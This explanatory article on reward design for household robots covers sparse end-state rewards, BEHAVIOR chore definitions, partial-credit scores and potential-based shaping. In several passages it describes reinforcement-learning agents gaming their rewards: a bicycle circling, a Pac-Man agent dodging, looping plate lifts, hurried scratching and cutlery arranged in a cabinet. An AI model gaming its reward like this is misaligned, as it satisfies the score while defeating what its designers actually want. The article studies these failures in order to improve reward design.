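# Why Designers Reward Only the Finished Task: Sparse Rewards and the Difficulty of Reward Design

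## Sparse rewards and the check at the end of a task

In reinforcement learning, a sparse reward stays the same at nearly every step of a task and changes only at rare events, usually success. A robot learning to set a table under a sparse reward might receive 1 when the table is ready and 0 at every step before that. A dense reward varies at most steps, for example with the distance between the robot's hand and the next plate. Sparse rewards tend to slow learning, because most early attempts fail and all failures receive the same reward, but many designers of robot systems still choose them.

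### States, actions and returns

Reinforcement learning trains a machine, called the agent, by letting it attempt a task and scoring its attempts numerically. A state describes the world at one moment, such as where each plate lies and the angle of each joint in the arm. In each state the agent picks an action, such as closing the gripper, and a new state follows. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy. One full attempt, recorded as a sequence of states and actions, is a trajectory.

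At each step the agent also receives a number, the reward, from a reward function that the designer has written. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total over the whole attempt, which is the return. Designers usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number a little below 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives one step later counts for 1% less.

### The end-state check

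Suppose a household wants a robot to set a table for four. Each place needs a plate, a fork, a knife and a glass, which makes 16 conditions. Each condition is a yes-or-no test, such as whether a fork lies within two centimetres of its mark. The goal set contains every state in which all 16 hold. The end-state check is then

r(s) = 1 if the state s lies in the goal set, and 0 otherwise.

Sixteen yes-or-no conditions can come out in 65,536 combinations, and the check pays for one of them.

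Robotics papers define success as a condition on the state. *DrS* (Mu, Liu and Su, 2024) defines the sparse reward as 1 in a success state and 0 elsewhere. *RoboEval* (Wang, Ung and colleagues, 2025), a set of simulated tasks for two-armed robots, defines success as a subset of all possible states, with thresholds on where objects are or what touches what. In *DISCOVER* (2025), a state achieves a goal when it is within a small distance of the goal, and that distance may include only some parts of the state, such as position. If only the positions of the tableware count, scratching the table doesn't affect whether the goal is achieved.

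Suppose a careful run finishes in 60 steps, where a step is a coarse move such as lifting a fork. A hurried run finishes in 57 because the robot drags the plates, which scratches the tabletop. Both runs pass because none of the 16 conditions covers the tabletop.

A dense reward for the same chore would reward the robot for moving its hand toward the next object, gripping it firmly, bringing it closer to its mark, and so on through all 16 objects. The designer would have to write a lot of code for this. Mu and colleagues describe a hand-made dense reward for opening a cabinet door that took more than 100 lines of code and 10 candidate terms. Their method learns a dense reward from data, and for the same door the designer writes two yes-or-no functions, which check whether the robot has grasped the handle and whether the door is open enough.

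### Rare, binary and final

People often use "sparse" for any of three properties of the table check: its value rarely changes, it has only two values, and it depends only on the final state. A reward can have some of these properties without the others.

Sparse rewards come rarely over the course of a task. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained a robot to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. Its arms take commands 50 times a second, and an attempt at folding a T-shirt may last 200 seconds, so the robot may carry out as many as 10,000 commands before a single yes-or-no judgment of whether it succeeded.

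A binary reward can give constant feedback, such as 1 whenever the gripper moves toward the next plate and 0 otherwise. A sparse reward can also take more than two values. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) uses two rewards for stacking blocks. One is given only when every block is within 5 cm of its target. The other counts the blocks in place, so it can take many values, but it is still very sparse because it changes only when a block reaches its target.

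The easiest property to overlook is whether the check depends only on the final state. In *LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026), a set of manipulation tests, a robot must lift jelly, return it and release it with no damage at any point in the run. The result is pass or fail, but the last state alone is not enough to determine it. A lightbulb task in *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) counts as done when the bulb's cumulative rotation exceeds one full turn, and the bulb's final angle does not show how many turns it made. Whether success has to last also matters. *Video2STL* (2026) reports that one policy for standing a peg upright reached the success condition at some moment in 59% of attempts but satisfied it in the final state in 5%. The robot often let go before the peg had settled.

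The scratch on the tabletop is still there when the robot stops, so a seventeenth condition could cover it. A knife swung past a guest's face leaves no trace on the finished table, so no condition on the tableware can detect it. The designer could add a flag to the state that switches on when the blade points at someone and stays on, so that the check could again use the final state. But somebody would have to define "points at someone", and a sensor would have to detect it as it happened.

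### Three ways to pay for success

The simplest sparse reward is +1 for success. In *BEE* (2026), robots plug in a phone charger, hang a snack on a rack and place a bowl on a plate. The reward is 0 until the task is complete, when it becomes 1 and the attempt ends.

Another variant gives a reward of −1 at every step until success. It is sparse even though it is never zero before the goal, because every step until then gets the same reward. Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* that this form is easy to write and fits well when the goal is to arrive as soon as possible, but that designers often choose dense rewards instead. Amin and colleagues use a similar reward, with −1 per step, 0 at success and a large negative number for a failed attempt. They call it a general sparse reward definition that suits essentially any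 task. Designers can also use the failure penalty to discourage unwanted behavior. In *ALOE* (2026), a laundry robot gets the penalty if it repeatedly shakes the clothes or hits the table.

Partial credit, the remaining variant, pays for the share of end conditions that hold, so a table with one glass missing earns 15/16.

The returns for the table-setting robot show how these differ. The last column adds a run that reaches a 100-step limit with one glass still in the cupboard.

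| Reward | Careful run, 60 steps | Hurried run, 57 steps, scratch | Out of time, one glass missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 at success, no discount | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| +1 at success, γ = 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0 |
| −1 per step until success | −60 | −57 | −100 |
| Partial credit, paid at the end | 1 | 1 | 0.94 |

The hurried run scores slightly higher than the careful run in two rows, and the careful run never scores higher. Training that works well will find that small advantage if the hurried run saves its three steps by dragging the plates.

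### What it takes to reward the manner

In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) use table setting as an example of how much a reward should capture. They list the layout of the cutlery, care with fragile plates, the comfort of people nearby (no knife pointing at them) and speed. A household might add being quiet while a child sleeps, or keeping fingers off the rims of the glasses. The layout concerns the end state, but most of the others are intermediate preferences, meaning preferences about how the robot does the task. Each one needs a definition, a sensor and a weight before it can be included in a reward function.

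| Preference | Definition | Sensor | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knives point away from people | The angle and distance that count as pointing | Tracking of every person and of the blade, at every step | Extra steps worth taking for a wider path |
| Gentle handling of plates | The hardest acceptable impact | Force sensing at the gripper or the table | Speed lost for each softer landing |
| Clean handling | The surfaces that are off limits | The exact point of contact on each object | Slips risked by an awkward grip |
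| Quiet | A loudness, and the hours when it matters | A microphone that can tell the robot from the radio | Speed again, and perhaps cleanliness |
| Speed | When the clock starts and stops | A clock | All of the above |

Speed is the only easy row, which may be one reason why it turns up in so many reward functions.

Weights are hard to choose even for a single preference. If the reward is −1 per step with a penalty p for a scratch, the hurried run scores −57 − p and the careful run −60, so p must exceed 3 for the careful run to score higher. But a robot that has not yet found a way to set the table without a scratch can stand still until the limit and score −100, which beats finishing if p is more than 43. So the penalty has to lie between 3 and 43, and the designer can't work out those bounds without knowing how long the runs take. If the designer adds a penalty for noise, the two penalties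 together must stay below 43, so that a hurried run that makes noise and leaves a scratch still beats standing still. A large extra penalty for failure would raise that limit, but the designer would have to choose its size too.

None of this is impossible, and RoboEval is the proof. Wang and colleagues give each measure of manner its own definition: counts of collisions and slips, the length of the path, the difference in height between the two hands, and jerk, which is how abruptly the acceleration changes. Larchenko (2026), in *Off-Policy RL with Online Inference Tuning*, describes a 2026 competition built on these measures, with 14 metrics for every attempt. If O is the outcome, made up of 70% success and 30% progress through the task's stages, the score is

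0.4·O + O·(0.3·safety + 0.2·efficiency + 0.1·coordination).

For each metric, a robot that matches or beats the median successful human demonstration gets full marks, and one that is twice as bad gets about half. Larchenko used the score as the reward and won with 0.988 out of 1.

That result counts against any strong claim that manner cannot be specified, but it also shows that the specification took work. The tasks run in a simulator, which can count every contact. The organisers collected 73 to 154 human demonstrations for each task as it appears in the contest, and they had to settle on the values 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The marks for stages also penalised nearly every successful human demonstration in two of the tasks. In box packing, 98 of 99 demonstrations closed the box, but only 2 of them passed every stage. In block stacking, 135 of 141 succeeded and 1 passed every stage. Larchenko notes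 that a robot loses points for a non-canonical method, such as touching only one of the two blocks.

There is no obvious limit to the number of things a designer could score. Torne and colleagues let participants name their own criteria for comparing attempts at plating a slice of toast, and the participants used 41 distinct labels across 295 comparisons.

Some reward terms for how a robot does a task are easy to add. The lightbulb paper uses a sparse reward equal to its own test of success, plus two small penalties, one for fast joint movement and one for abrupt changes of action. Unlike a rule about knives and guests, these penalties use quantities the robot already measures, and their definitions stay the same across all the paper's tasks.

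### What, and not how

This suggests that designers settle for sparse rewards because the end result of a chore is easy to verify and the manner of doing it is hard to specify. Each part of this explanation could be wrong on its own. Some results are hard to verify, such as a neatly folded shirt. Designers may be able to specify the manner with reasonable effort, as in the competition. They may also reward the result for some other reason. Amin and colleagues did so because they wanted one definition that would serve both laundry and espresso. This is close to saying that manner is hard to specify, but it concerns many tasks at once, and a designer with only one task might choose differently.

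Designers also have a principled reason to reward only the end of a task. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in their standard textbook on reinforcement learning, tell designers that the reward should communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". Booth, Knox and colleagues quote this line in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and take it to imply that a reward function should encode only the true task metric. Such metrics are often sparse. Booth and colleagues add that designers seldom follow the advice. The advice makes sense in chess, where a program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture them and lose the game.

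But "how" can refer to either a method or a standard of conduct. "Fetch the plates first" is the designer's guess at a good method, and a robot that finds a better one should be free to use it. "Keep the knife away from the guests" is something the household wants for its own sake, whatever method the robot uses, so it is part of the "what" even though it concerns how the robot works. The chess argument is a good reason to leave out guesses about method, but not wishes about conduct. An end-state check leaves out both.

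This makes choosing a reward an alignment problem, in which the designer tries to match what the agent learns to pursue to what the designer wants. A person setting a table for someone else knows without being told not to damage it, but an agent that learns from reward alone gives no weight to anything the reward function omits. The designer may care far more about the tabletop than about saving three steps, but under a reward of −1 per step, saving them adds 3 to the return and keeping the tabletop intact adds nothing.

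Many current robots begin training by imitating human demonstrations, and they pick up some of the demonstrators' habits. How many of these habits survive depends on the demonstrations and on what later training rewards. Torne and colleagues had a real robot arm set out two plates, cutlery and a cup, starting from demonstrations of mixed quality. The versions that then learned from success and failure alone put the items in the right places but often dropped the plates.

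## How benchmarks define a finished chore

If the result of a chore is easy to put into words, people with no technical training should be able to write it down. A Stanford-led team came close to testing this when they built BEHAVIOR, a collection of household chores for simulated robots. They paid members of the public to state, in a formal language, when a chore counts as finished. *BEHAVIOR* (Srivastava, Li et al., 2021) covered 100 chores, and *BEHAVIOR-1K* (Li, Zhang et al., 2024) extended the collection to 1,000.

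### Two sets of states

BEHAVIOR defines a chore as two sets of states. The chore may begin in any state in S₀ and counts as finished in any state in S_g. The robot has to bring the world from a state in S₀ to one in S_g, and it may take any route because only the end state is checked.

S_g contains too many states to list, since moving a fork by a millimetre produces a new one, so annotators describe the set in a language called BDDL (BEHAVIOR Domain Definition Language). BDDL uses predicates, which are yes-or-no statements about one or two objects, such as "the fork is next to the plate" or "the towel is soaked". Annotators join predicates with words like "and", "not" and "every". At each step, a program reads positions, temperatures and other quantities from the simulator to check which predicates hold.

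A rule defines each predicate. Li and colleagues count one object as on top of another if they touch and the second is directly below the first one's centre of mass. Two objects are next to each other if the gap between them is under a limit that grows with their size. A cup counts as full when liquid fills more than half of its volume.

These rules are loose because household goals are imprecise. *Adaptation of Task Goal States from Prior Knowledge* (2025) notes that washed cutlery has a zone in the drawer but no exact position there, and that an emptied cup may still hold a little water. Srivastava and colleagues contrast BDDL with benchmarks that fix a target position for every object, and they consider such goals far more specific than people's own idea of a chore.

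Some predicates depend on the past. A chicken leg counts as cooked if it has reached 74°C at some point without ever getting hot enough to burn, so the simulator stores the highest temperature each piece of food has reached. A flag for whether a knife has ever pointed at a guest would work the same way, so BDDL could cover some facts about how the robot did the chore. BEHAVIOR can't use that flag yet, because Li and colleagues left out every chore that involves other people, who are still too hard to simulate realistically.

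### A real definition of a set table

The table in the previous section, with its 16 conditions and two-centimetre tolerance, was invented. BEHAVIOR's *setting_the_table-0* is a real one, for two people. At the start, two plates are in a kitchen cabinet, two cupcakes are in the refrigerator, and two forks and two knives lie on the sink. The table stands in the dining room. The chore is finished when all of the following hold:

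- Every plate is on the table.
- The cupcakes and plates pair off, with each cupcake on its own plate.
- The forks and plates pair off, with each fork next to its own plate.
- The knives and plates pair off, with each knife next to its own plate.

With two of everything, that makes eight conditions. An enormous number of arrangements satisfy them. Either cupcake can go on either plate, and likewise for the forks and knives. The plates can be side by side or at opposite ends of the table. A fork can lie to the left or right of the plate or above it, and it can be upside down.

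The eight conditions also omit much that a household would care about. The robot must open the refrigerator to reach the cupcakes, but it doesn't have to close the door afterward or let go of the last knife. No condition covers the tabletop, although Li and colleagues gave annotators a predicate for scratches. They treat a scratch as existing damage that a robot can remove with emery paper, like rust.

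Annotators could choose to write stricter definitions. In a definition for serving hors d'oeuvres, which Srivastava and colleagues print in full, one tray must hold all the sausages and no cherries, and another must hold all the cherries and no sausages. The annotator expressed a matter of taste, keeping the two foods apart, as a condition on the final state.

### Who wrote the definitions

Srivastava and colleagues hired freelancers in the United States through Upwork to keep their own biases out of the definitions. The freelancers needed no background in logic or programming. Each one chose rooms and objects from menus and assembled the start and goal conditions from graphical blocks. They could press a button to test whether the goal was feasible in up to three simulated homes. The pay was $15 per definition, or roughly $20 to $30 an hour, so each definition took about 30 to 45 minutes.

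The 100 chores have two definitions each. Li and colleagues collected only one for each of their 1,000 chores, so their collection captures less of the variation in how people understand a chore.

Li and colleagues chose the chores with a survey. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, 1,461 people in the United States rated activities from 1 to 10 by how much they wanted a robot to do them. Each of about 2,090 activities received 50 ratings. Scrubbing the bathroom floor ranked near the top and playing games near the bottom. They took the 909 activities with the highest scores and added 91 from the earlier collection. Every question about chores had the same form, so respondents could not describe how they would want a robot to scrub the floor.

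Five experienced annotators then checked a sample of the work. They approved at least 96.8% of the supporting labels, which record the how-to articles behind each chore, the objects in those articles and the objects' properties. They graded the definitions themselves on a scale from 1 to 5, on four questions:

- whether the objects were relevant
- whether their starting places made sense
- whether the goals were relevant
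- whether the definition as a whole was reasonable

The annotators' average scores ranged from 4.88 to 4.98. These are very high, but the annotators did not grade completeness, and a relevant and reasonable definition can still leave things out.

Half an hour of work by a layperson seems like little compared with the work of designing a reward by hand for opening a cabinet door. This is partly because the researchers had already written the rule behind every predicate, and the simulator gives the program the exact state of every object. In the first version of BEHAVIOR, checking the conditions took about half a millisecond per step.

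A robot in a real kitchen would have to use its cameras to tell whether the fork is next to the plate. Li and colleagues tested a real robot on one chore, collecting rubbish. In some runs a person chose every action, and some of those runs still failed because the robot's object detector did not find the bottle or the cup.

The definitions are good evidence that people can describe the result of a chore, but BDDL describes only states, so we can't conclude from them that people are unable to describe how it should be done. Annotators had no block for limiting noise or handling the plates gently.

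The chosen chores also tend to have results that are easy to describe. Before the survey, Li and colleagues removed activities that BDDL or the simulator could not handle. They dropped setting up a nativity scene because the arrangement is too fine-grained for BDDL, and sweetening food because the robot would need a sense other than sight.

### What people leave out of a result

Some definitions omit conditions that the language could express. In the definition for cleaning the bottom of an iron, the iron begins tarnished, switched on, and standing on an ironing board with a newspaper on it. The only goal condition is that no tarnish covers the iron, so a robot that cleans the iron and leaves it switched on has finished the chore. The annotator had a predicate for "switched on" and used it to describe the starting state.

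The definition for cleaning a laundry room has the opposite fault. It requires a dust-free dryer and a washing machine that is free of mould and full of vinegar. The annotator seems to have recorded the vinegar, a step in the cleaning, as part of the result. A robot that then rinsed out the machine, as most people would want, would no longer meet the goal.

In the first version of BDDL, opening a window by a crack changed it from "not open" to "open", which could be enough to finish a chore. Cups had the same problem with "filled" and "not filled". The new version has separate predicates for "open" and "closed", and for "filled" and "empty", so a half-full cup is neither filled nor empty. When an annotator writes "not filled", the software replaces it with "empty". Li and colleagues assume the annotator meant empty, because "people tend not to add expressions that seem like common sense".

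That repair works because "not filled" has one likely meaning. Software cannot supply a condition that nobody wrote, such as that the iron must be off or the refrigerator shut.

People also disagree about what result a chore should produce. Srivastava and colleagues write that the definition of a chore can differ by time, place or person. For table setting, an older version of the same BEHAVIOR definition has hamburgers and place mats, with each fork on a mat, and no knives. BEHAVIOR's *set_a_table_for_a_tea_party-0* has Danish pastries, honey, jam and napkins.

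One person can easily write down an acceptable result for one occasion, though it will leave out whatever seems too obvious to mention. Writing one that suits every household is much harder. Designers can partly avoid this problem by giving each household its own definition, since each takes less than an hour to write, but this does not work for a single reward that has to serve every home.

### Partial credit

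Srivastava and colleagues use partial credit as their main measure, a score called Q. The software first works out every combination of conditions that would finish the chore. For the table there are eight combinations, because there are two ways to pair the cupcakes with the plates, two for the forks and two for the knives. Each combination Cᵢ contains eight conditions. The score is

Q = maxᵢ (number of conditions in Cᵢ that hold) / (number of conditions in Cᵢ).

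Suppose both plates are on the table with a cupcake on each, and one fork lies next to the left plate. The other fork and both knives are still on the sink. Four conditions hold in the combinations that assign the fork on the table to the right plate, and five hold in those that assign it to the left plate. Q is the higher score, 5/8, so the robot does not lose credit for its choice of fork.

Partial credit has a weakness that the full check lacks. The conditions on the cutlery refer only to the plates, which start in the cabinet, so a robot could earn partial credit by carrying the cupcakes, forks and knives to the cabinet and arranging everything there.

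| State of the house | Conditions met | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Plates and cupcakes on the table, one fork in place, the rest on the sink | 5 of 8 | 0.63 |
| Table bare, cupcakes and cutlery arranged with the plates in the cabinet | 6 of 8 | 0.75 |
| Everything in place, refrigerator open | 8 of 8 | 1 |

The bare table gets more credit than the half-set one. This matters most when Q also serves as a training reward. Srivastava and colleagues trained robots with Q, giving a reward of 1 for each condition met, but the robots learned almost nothing from it on the full chores. Li and colleagues trained on the success signal from the definitions instead.

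The organisers of the annual BEHAVIOR Challenge rank robots by Q because they consider it smoother and more reliable than the full-success rate for comparing policies. The 2025 challenge had 50 chores, which averaged 6.6 minutes, and 200 human demonstrations of each. BEHAVIOR's *Challenge Leaderboard* has 18 entries. The winner, an independent team called Robot Learning Collective, fully completed 12.4% of its attempts on held-out versions of the chores, with a Q of 0.26. A team from NVIDIA Research came second with 11.4% and 0.25.

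Partial credit for unfinished chores made up 0.136 of the winning Q, more than the 0.124 from full successes, so the average failed attempt met about 16% of its conditions. When every attempt at a chore failed, the winners usually traced the failure to one tricky step, either a very precise movement or a sequence the robot had to follow exactly.

The choice of measure also affected the ranking. On the public versions of the chores, the winning team had the highest Q, 0.26 against 0.19 for the next best, but it fully completed 11.2% of its attempts. Three other teams had higher completion rates, at 14.4%, 14.0% and 12.8%.

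The 2026 challenge has 100 chores and again ranks teams by their average score, which includes partial credit. Under the rules in BEHAVIOR (2026), the organisers run the top few entries on hidden versions of the chores, and those scores decide the ranking. Each attempt has a time limit, which is almost 11 hours for the longest chore, and a robot gains no credit for finishing early. Submissions closed on 16 October, and the organisers planned to announce the winners on 4 November, but the front page of BEHAVIOR still listed none on 17 November.

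### Measures of manner that do not count towards success

Srivastava and colleagues did not ignore how a robot works. They note that a solution may be useless in practice if it takes too long or disrupts the home, and they define six secondary metrics, which they call efficiency metrics:

- simulated time
- the distance that the robot's base travels
- the distance that the left hand moves while touching an object
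- the distance that the right hand moves while touching an object
- kinematic disarrangement, which is how far the robot displaces objects
- logical disarrangement, which is how many changes the robot makes to the predicates that hold

None of the six affects Q or success. To make the numbers comparable across chores, Srivastava and colleagues also express them relative to human performance, using 500 demonstrations that people recorded in virtual reality.

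Li and colleagues report three of these metrics for CollectTrash, in which the robot throws two bottles and two cups into a bin. They compare a policy that controls the robot's joints directly with two that choose from ready-made actions such as "pick" and "navigate". One of those two also uses its last few observations.

| Policy | Full success | Distance travelled | Simulated time | Objects displaced by |
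|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | 0% | 27.58 m | 16.67 s | 0.00 m |
| Ready-made actions | 42% | 17.98 m | 13.95 s | 12.34 m |
| Ready-made actions with memory | 63% | 15.33 m | 12.48 s | 10.82 m |

The policy that failed every time scored perfectly on disarrangement because it never moved anything. A designer who penalized disarrangement in the reward would face the same problem as with the table-setting robot, which stands still to avoid a penalty for scratches.

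The other two figures are hard to interpret. The difference between 12.34 m and 10.82 m is small compared with the variation in each (5.01 m and 3.90 m). The metric also adds up all movement of objects, including the movement that the chore requires. Four pieces of rubbish that each travel 2.7 m to the bin would account for the 10.82 m, but so would two pieces of rubbish and a vase that the robot knocked across the room. To separate the two cases, the designer would also have to specify, for each chore, which objects the robot is supposed to move and how far.

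The simulation also leaves out some accidents the metric might catch. For the two policies with ready-made actions, the software checked that the robot could reach each action's final pose without colliding there, then put the robot straight into that pose, so its arm could not knock over a glass on the way. Li and colleagues made this simplification to speed up training.

Most of the six metrics measure economy, which is only one part of doing a chore well and can conflict with the other parts. In the human demonstrations, Srivastava and colleagues found a person reshelving library books who preferred to carry them one at a time. They point out that this scores worse on time, travel and hand movement than carrying a stack or using both hands. People may well do it to avoid dropping books, which the metrics don't reward.

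Some contests do score how the robot works. *Robots make beds, shelve books as China's robot games leave stadium* (Tao, 2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, describes the household event at the second World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026. In a smart apartment in Beijing, 38 teams competed for 300 points, with 75 for tidying the living room, 100 for folding clothes, and 125 for washing and hanging laundry. A delivery interrupted the chores, and the robot had to fetch the parcel and then resume. The organisers deducted points for collisions, dropped items and crossing boundaries. If a person stepped in to help, the whole run counted as remote control, which carried half weight.

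Dropping an item can affect a robot's score very differently under the two sets of rules. Robot Learning Collective reports that its robot, after long training on all 50 chores, learned to use skills from other chores to pick up items it had dropped. In the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a robot that does this loses only time, which does not count toward Q. In Beijing, it would have lost points for the drop even if it had picked the item up again.

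The hotel event at the same games also awarded marks for neatness. Its director, Li Ziye, said a robot could not earn a high score just by finishing within the 30-minute limit. Neatness is a property of the result, so an end-state check could include it in principle. In BDDL, though, a precise arrangement of towels would pose the same difficulty as the nativity scene.

The organisers in Beijing avoided some of the difficulty of specifying how a chore should be done by penalising faults that are easy to spot. An observer can count collisions, drops and crossed boundaries without measuring force or noise. But the organisers still had to decide how many points to deduct for each fault, relative to the 300 points for the chores, just as the designer of the table-setting reward has to choose a penalty for a scratch.

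## What theory says about rewarding only the end

The organisers in Beijing deducted points for faults in how a robot worked. A designer can also add rewards for useful steps, such as lifting a plate, to speed up learning. This is called reward shaping, and it is the usual alternative to rewarding only the finished task. Theorists have worked out when these rewards are safe and what drawbacks come from leaving them out.

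### How a bonus for a step can go wrong

Take the table for four, with a reward of 1 when the table is ready and γ = 0.99. The careful run of 60 steps has a return of 0.55. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 0.05 each time the robot lifts a plate. The robot can lift a plate, put it down and lift it again, which earns the bonus at every second step. If it never stops, its return is

0.05 + 0.05γ² + 0.05γ⁴ + … = 0.05 / (1 − γ²) = 0.05 / 0.0199 ≈ 2.51.

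A robot that sets the table and lifts each of the four plates once earns at most 0.55 + 0.20 = 0.75, so the best policy under this reward never sets the table. Even with a limit of 100 steps, the loop returns 1.59, more than twice 0.75. The designer would have to cut the lifting bonus to about 0.012 for setting the table to earn as much as looping forever.

Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, happens when a robot scores well on the stated reward in a way its designer did not want. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but did not penalise it for driving away, so it rode in circles around its starting point. Klassen (2016) gives a numerical example in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Each move loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and the designer adds 3 for every move in the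 right direction. A move forward and a move back then earn a total of 2 − 1 = 1 point, so moving back and forth for long enough earns more than reaching the goal.

Giving each bonus only once removes the endless loop, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which examines reward functions written by language models, warns that a one-time bonus can still change which runs score best. Suppose one plate is already in place when the robot starts. Lifting it and putting it back earns a 0.05 bonus but delays the final reward by two steps, which lowers its value by 0.011, so the best policy includes this unnecessary lift.

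Bonuses at every step are riskier because they can favour longer runs. In *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*, Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2021) trained a program on a small Pac-Man game and rewarded it for each step it survived. It learned to dodge the ghost instead of eating the food, and won far fewer games than a program without that bonus.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

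Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids these errors. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), the potential, which estimates how promising the state is. A step from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The robot gains reward when it moves to a more promising state and loses reward when it moves back. According to the theorem, this extra reward does not change which policies are optimal, whatever Φ the designer chooses.

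The proof is short. Suppose a run passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ. Over the whole run, shaping adds

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. The same happens for every later state except the last, which leaves

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

If Φ is zero wherever a run ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The totals of all runs from the same starting state change by this same amount, so their ranking does not change.

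Klassen's slides prove the theorem using the value of each action. Let Q(s, a) be the best return the robot can expect after taking action a in state s. It equals the expected reward for the step plus γ times the highest Q available in the next state. This equation still holds if we replace Q(s, a) with Q(s, a) − Φ(s) everywhere and the original reward R with R + F. Shaping therefore subtracts the same amount, Φ(s), from the value of every action in s, so the best action stays the best. It also subtracts Φ(s) from the value of any policy in s, so a policy that is nearly optimal with shaping is also nearly optimal without it.

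Now suppose Φ is 0.05 whenever a plate is in the air and 0 otherwise. Lifting a plate earns a reward of 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495. Putting it down one step later gives a reward of −0.05, which is −0.0495 after discounting, so the loop earns zero in total.

| Reward, with γ = 0.99 | Set the table in 60 steps | Lift and lower a plate for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at success | 0.55 | 0 |
| 1 at success, 0.05 for every lift | at most 0.75 | 2.51 |
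| 1 at success, plus F with Φ = 0.05 while a plate is in the air | 0.55 | 0 |

Ng and colleagues also showed that this form is necessary unless the designer knows more about the task, because any other extra reward that depends only on the step changes the optimal policy in at least one task. A designer who knows how the robot's actions change the world has more freedom, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) describes all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies.

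The requirement that Φ is zero at the end is easy to overlook when attempts have a time limit. Suppose Φ is 0.05 times the number of objects in place, and the robot runs out of time after 100 steps with 15 of the 16 objects in place and one glass missing. Φ is then 0.75, and if the designer does not reset it to zero, the robot keeps 0.99¹⁰⁰ × 0.75 = 0.27 for a failed attempt.

Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, add a practical rule that Φ should stay below the reward for success. If each object in place were worth 0.1, the potential before the last glass would be 1.5, and placing that glass would earn 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. Waiting would earn only −0.015 per step, but waiting forever would earn a discounted total of −1.5, so finishing is still the better choice, as the theorem requires. But a robot early in training has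 poor estimates of the distant future, and it may learn to put off the last step.

Potential-based shaping never changes the ranking of policies. If the best policy under the original reward scratches the table, it remains the best after the designer adds a potential for gentle handling. To make a gentler policy rank first, the designer has to add a different kind of reward, such as a penalty for scratches, and the theorem does not determine how large that penalty should be.

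### Where the potential comes from

The theorem allows any Φ, but a bad one can slow learning down. Klassen notes that the ideal Φ is the best return achievable from each state. With this Φ, the right action earns 0 on average and every worse action earns less, so the robot never has to look more than one step ahead. But this Φ is also what the robot is trying to learn. One line of work in Devidze's *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) starts from an expert who already has the optimal policy and its values.

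In simple worlds, a designer can guess a good potential. Klassen describes a robot on a grid whose moves succeed 80% of the time. The potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which is roughly minus the number of steps left. For setting a table, the number of objects in place is an obvious choice, but it doesn't change while the robot carries a glass across the kitchen. The designer could add the distance from the hand to the glass and from the glass to its mark, but that takes much of the same work as writing a dense reward. Mistakes in a potential do less damage, though. For example, BEHAVIOR's partial-credit score would also work as a potential. It might still draw the robot towards arranging the cutlery inside the cabinet, but the robot would later lose that credit, and the best policy would still set the table.

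Several robotics projects from 2026 learn the potential from data. Müller and Kudenko show a vision-language model two camera images of a simulated robot arm, ask which is closer to the goal, and fit Φ to the answers. The answers are often wrong. On one set of tasks, the model chose the second image in about 80% or more of the comparisons, although every pair appeared in both orders. Some comparisons are also hard for people, such as whether a hand that has lost its grip on a half-open door is ahead of one firmly holding the handle of a closed door. In one test, Müller and Kudenko reversed every label, and the arm still learned to open the door.

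*Rewarding DINO* (2026), a model that predicts rewards from images, also keeps a yes-or-no success signal as the base reward and adds its predictions as a potential. *Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies the theorem to a real arm that inserts pegs, opens boxes and unscrews light bulbs. A language model writes a short program that computes Φ from the tracked positions of points on the gripper and the objects, and an optimiser tunes the program's numerical parameters on five demonstrations. The arm learned faster than with the success signal alone.

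Xu and colleagues also describe a drawback of the cancellation in the proof, which they call potential collapse. A robot that carries an object almost to the goal and then drops it ends in a state with a low potential, so its return is nearly the same as if it had never picked the object up. To fix this, they store the highest level of progress reached so far as part of the state and add a second potential that depends on this record, so it does not fall when the robot drops the object. They prove that this change preserves the optimal policy when γ is below 1. If attempts end at a time limit, however, the second potential must also return to zero at the end, and the robot then loses the credit for its progress.

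In all three projects, the yes-or-no test still defines the task, and the potential Φ only guides learning. This fits Sutton and Barto's advice to reward what the designer wants achieved. Designers can put their guesses about how to achieve it into Φ, where a wrong guess slows training but does not change the goal.

### The search for a first success

Designers go to this trouble because a robot can learn almost nothing from an end reward until it first succeeds. Suppose the robot has ten choices at each step and only one sequence of choices sets the table. A six-step task has 10⁶ sequences, so a robot that chooses at random needs about a million tries on average. At one try per minute, that takes nearly two years. A sixteen-step task needs about 10¹⁶ tries, or 19 billion years. If the robot received a signal after each step showing whether its choice was right, it would need about ten tries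 per step, or 60 for six steps and 160 for sixteen.

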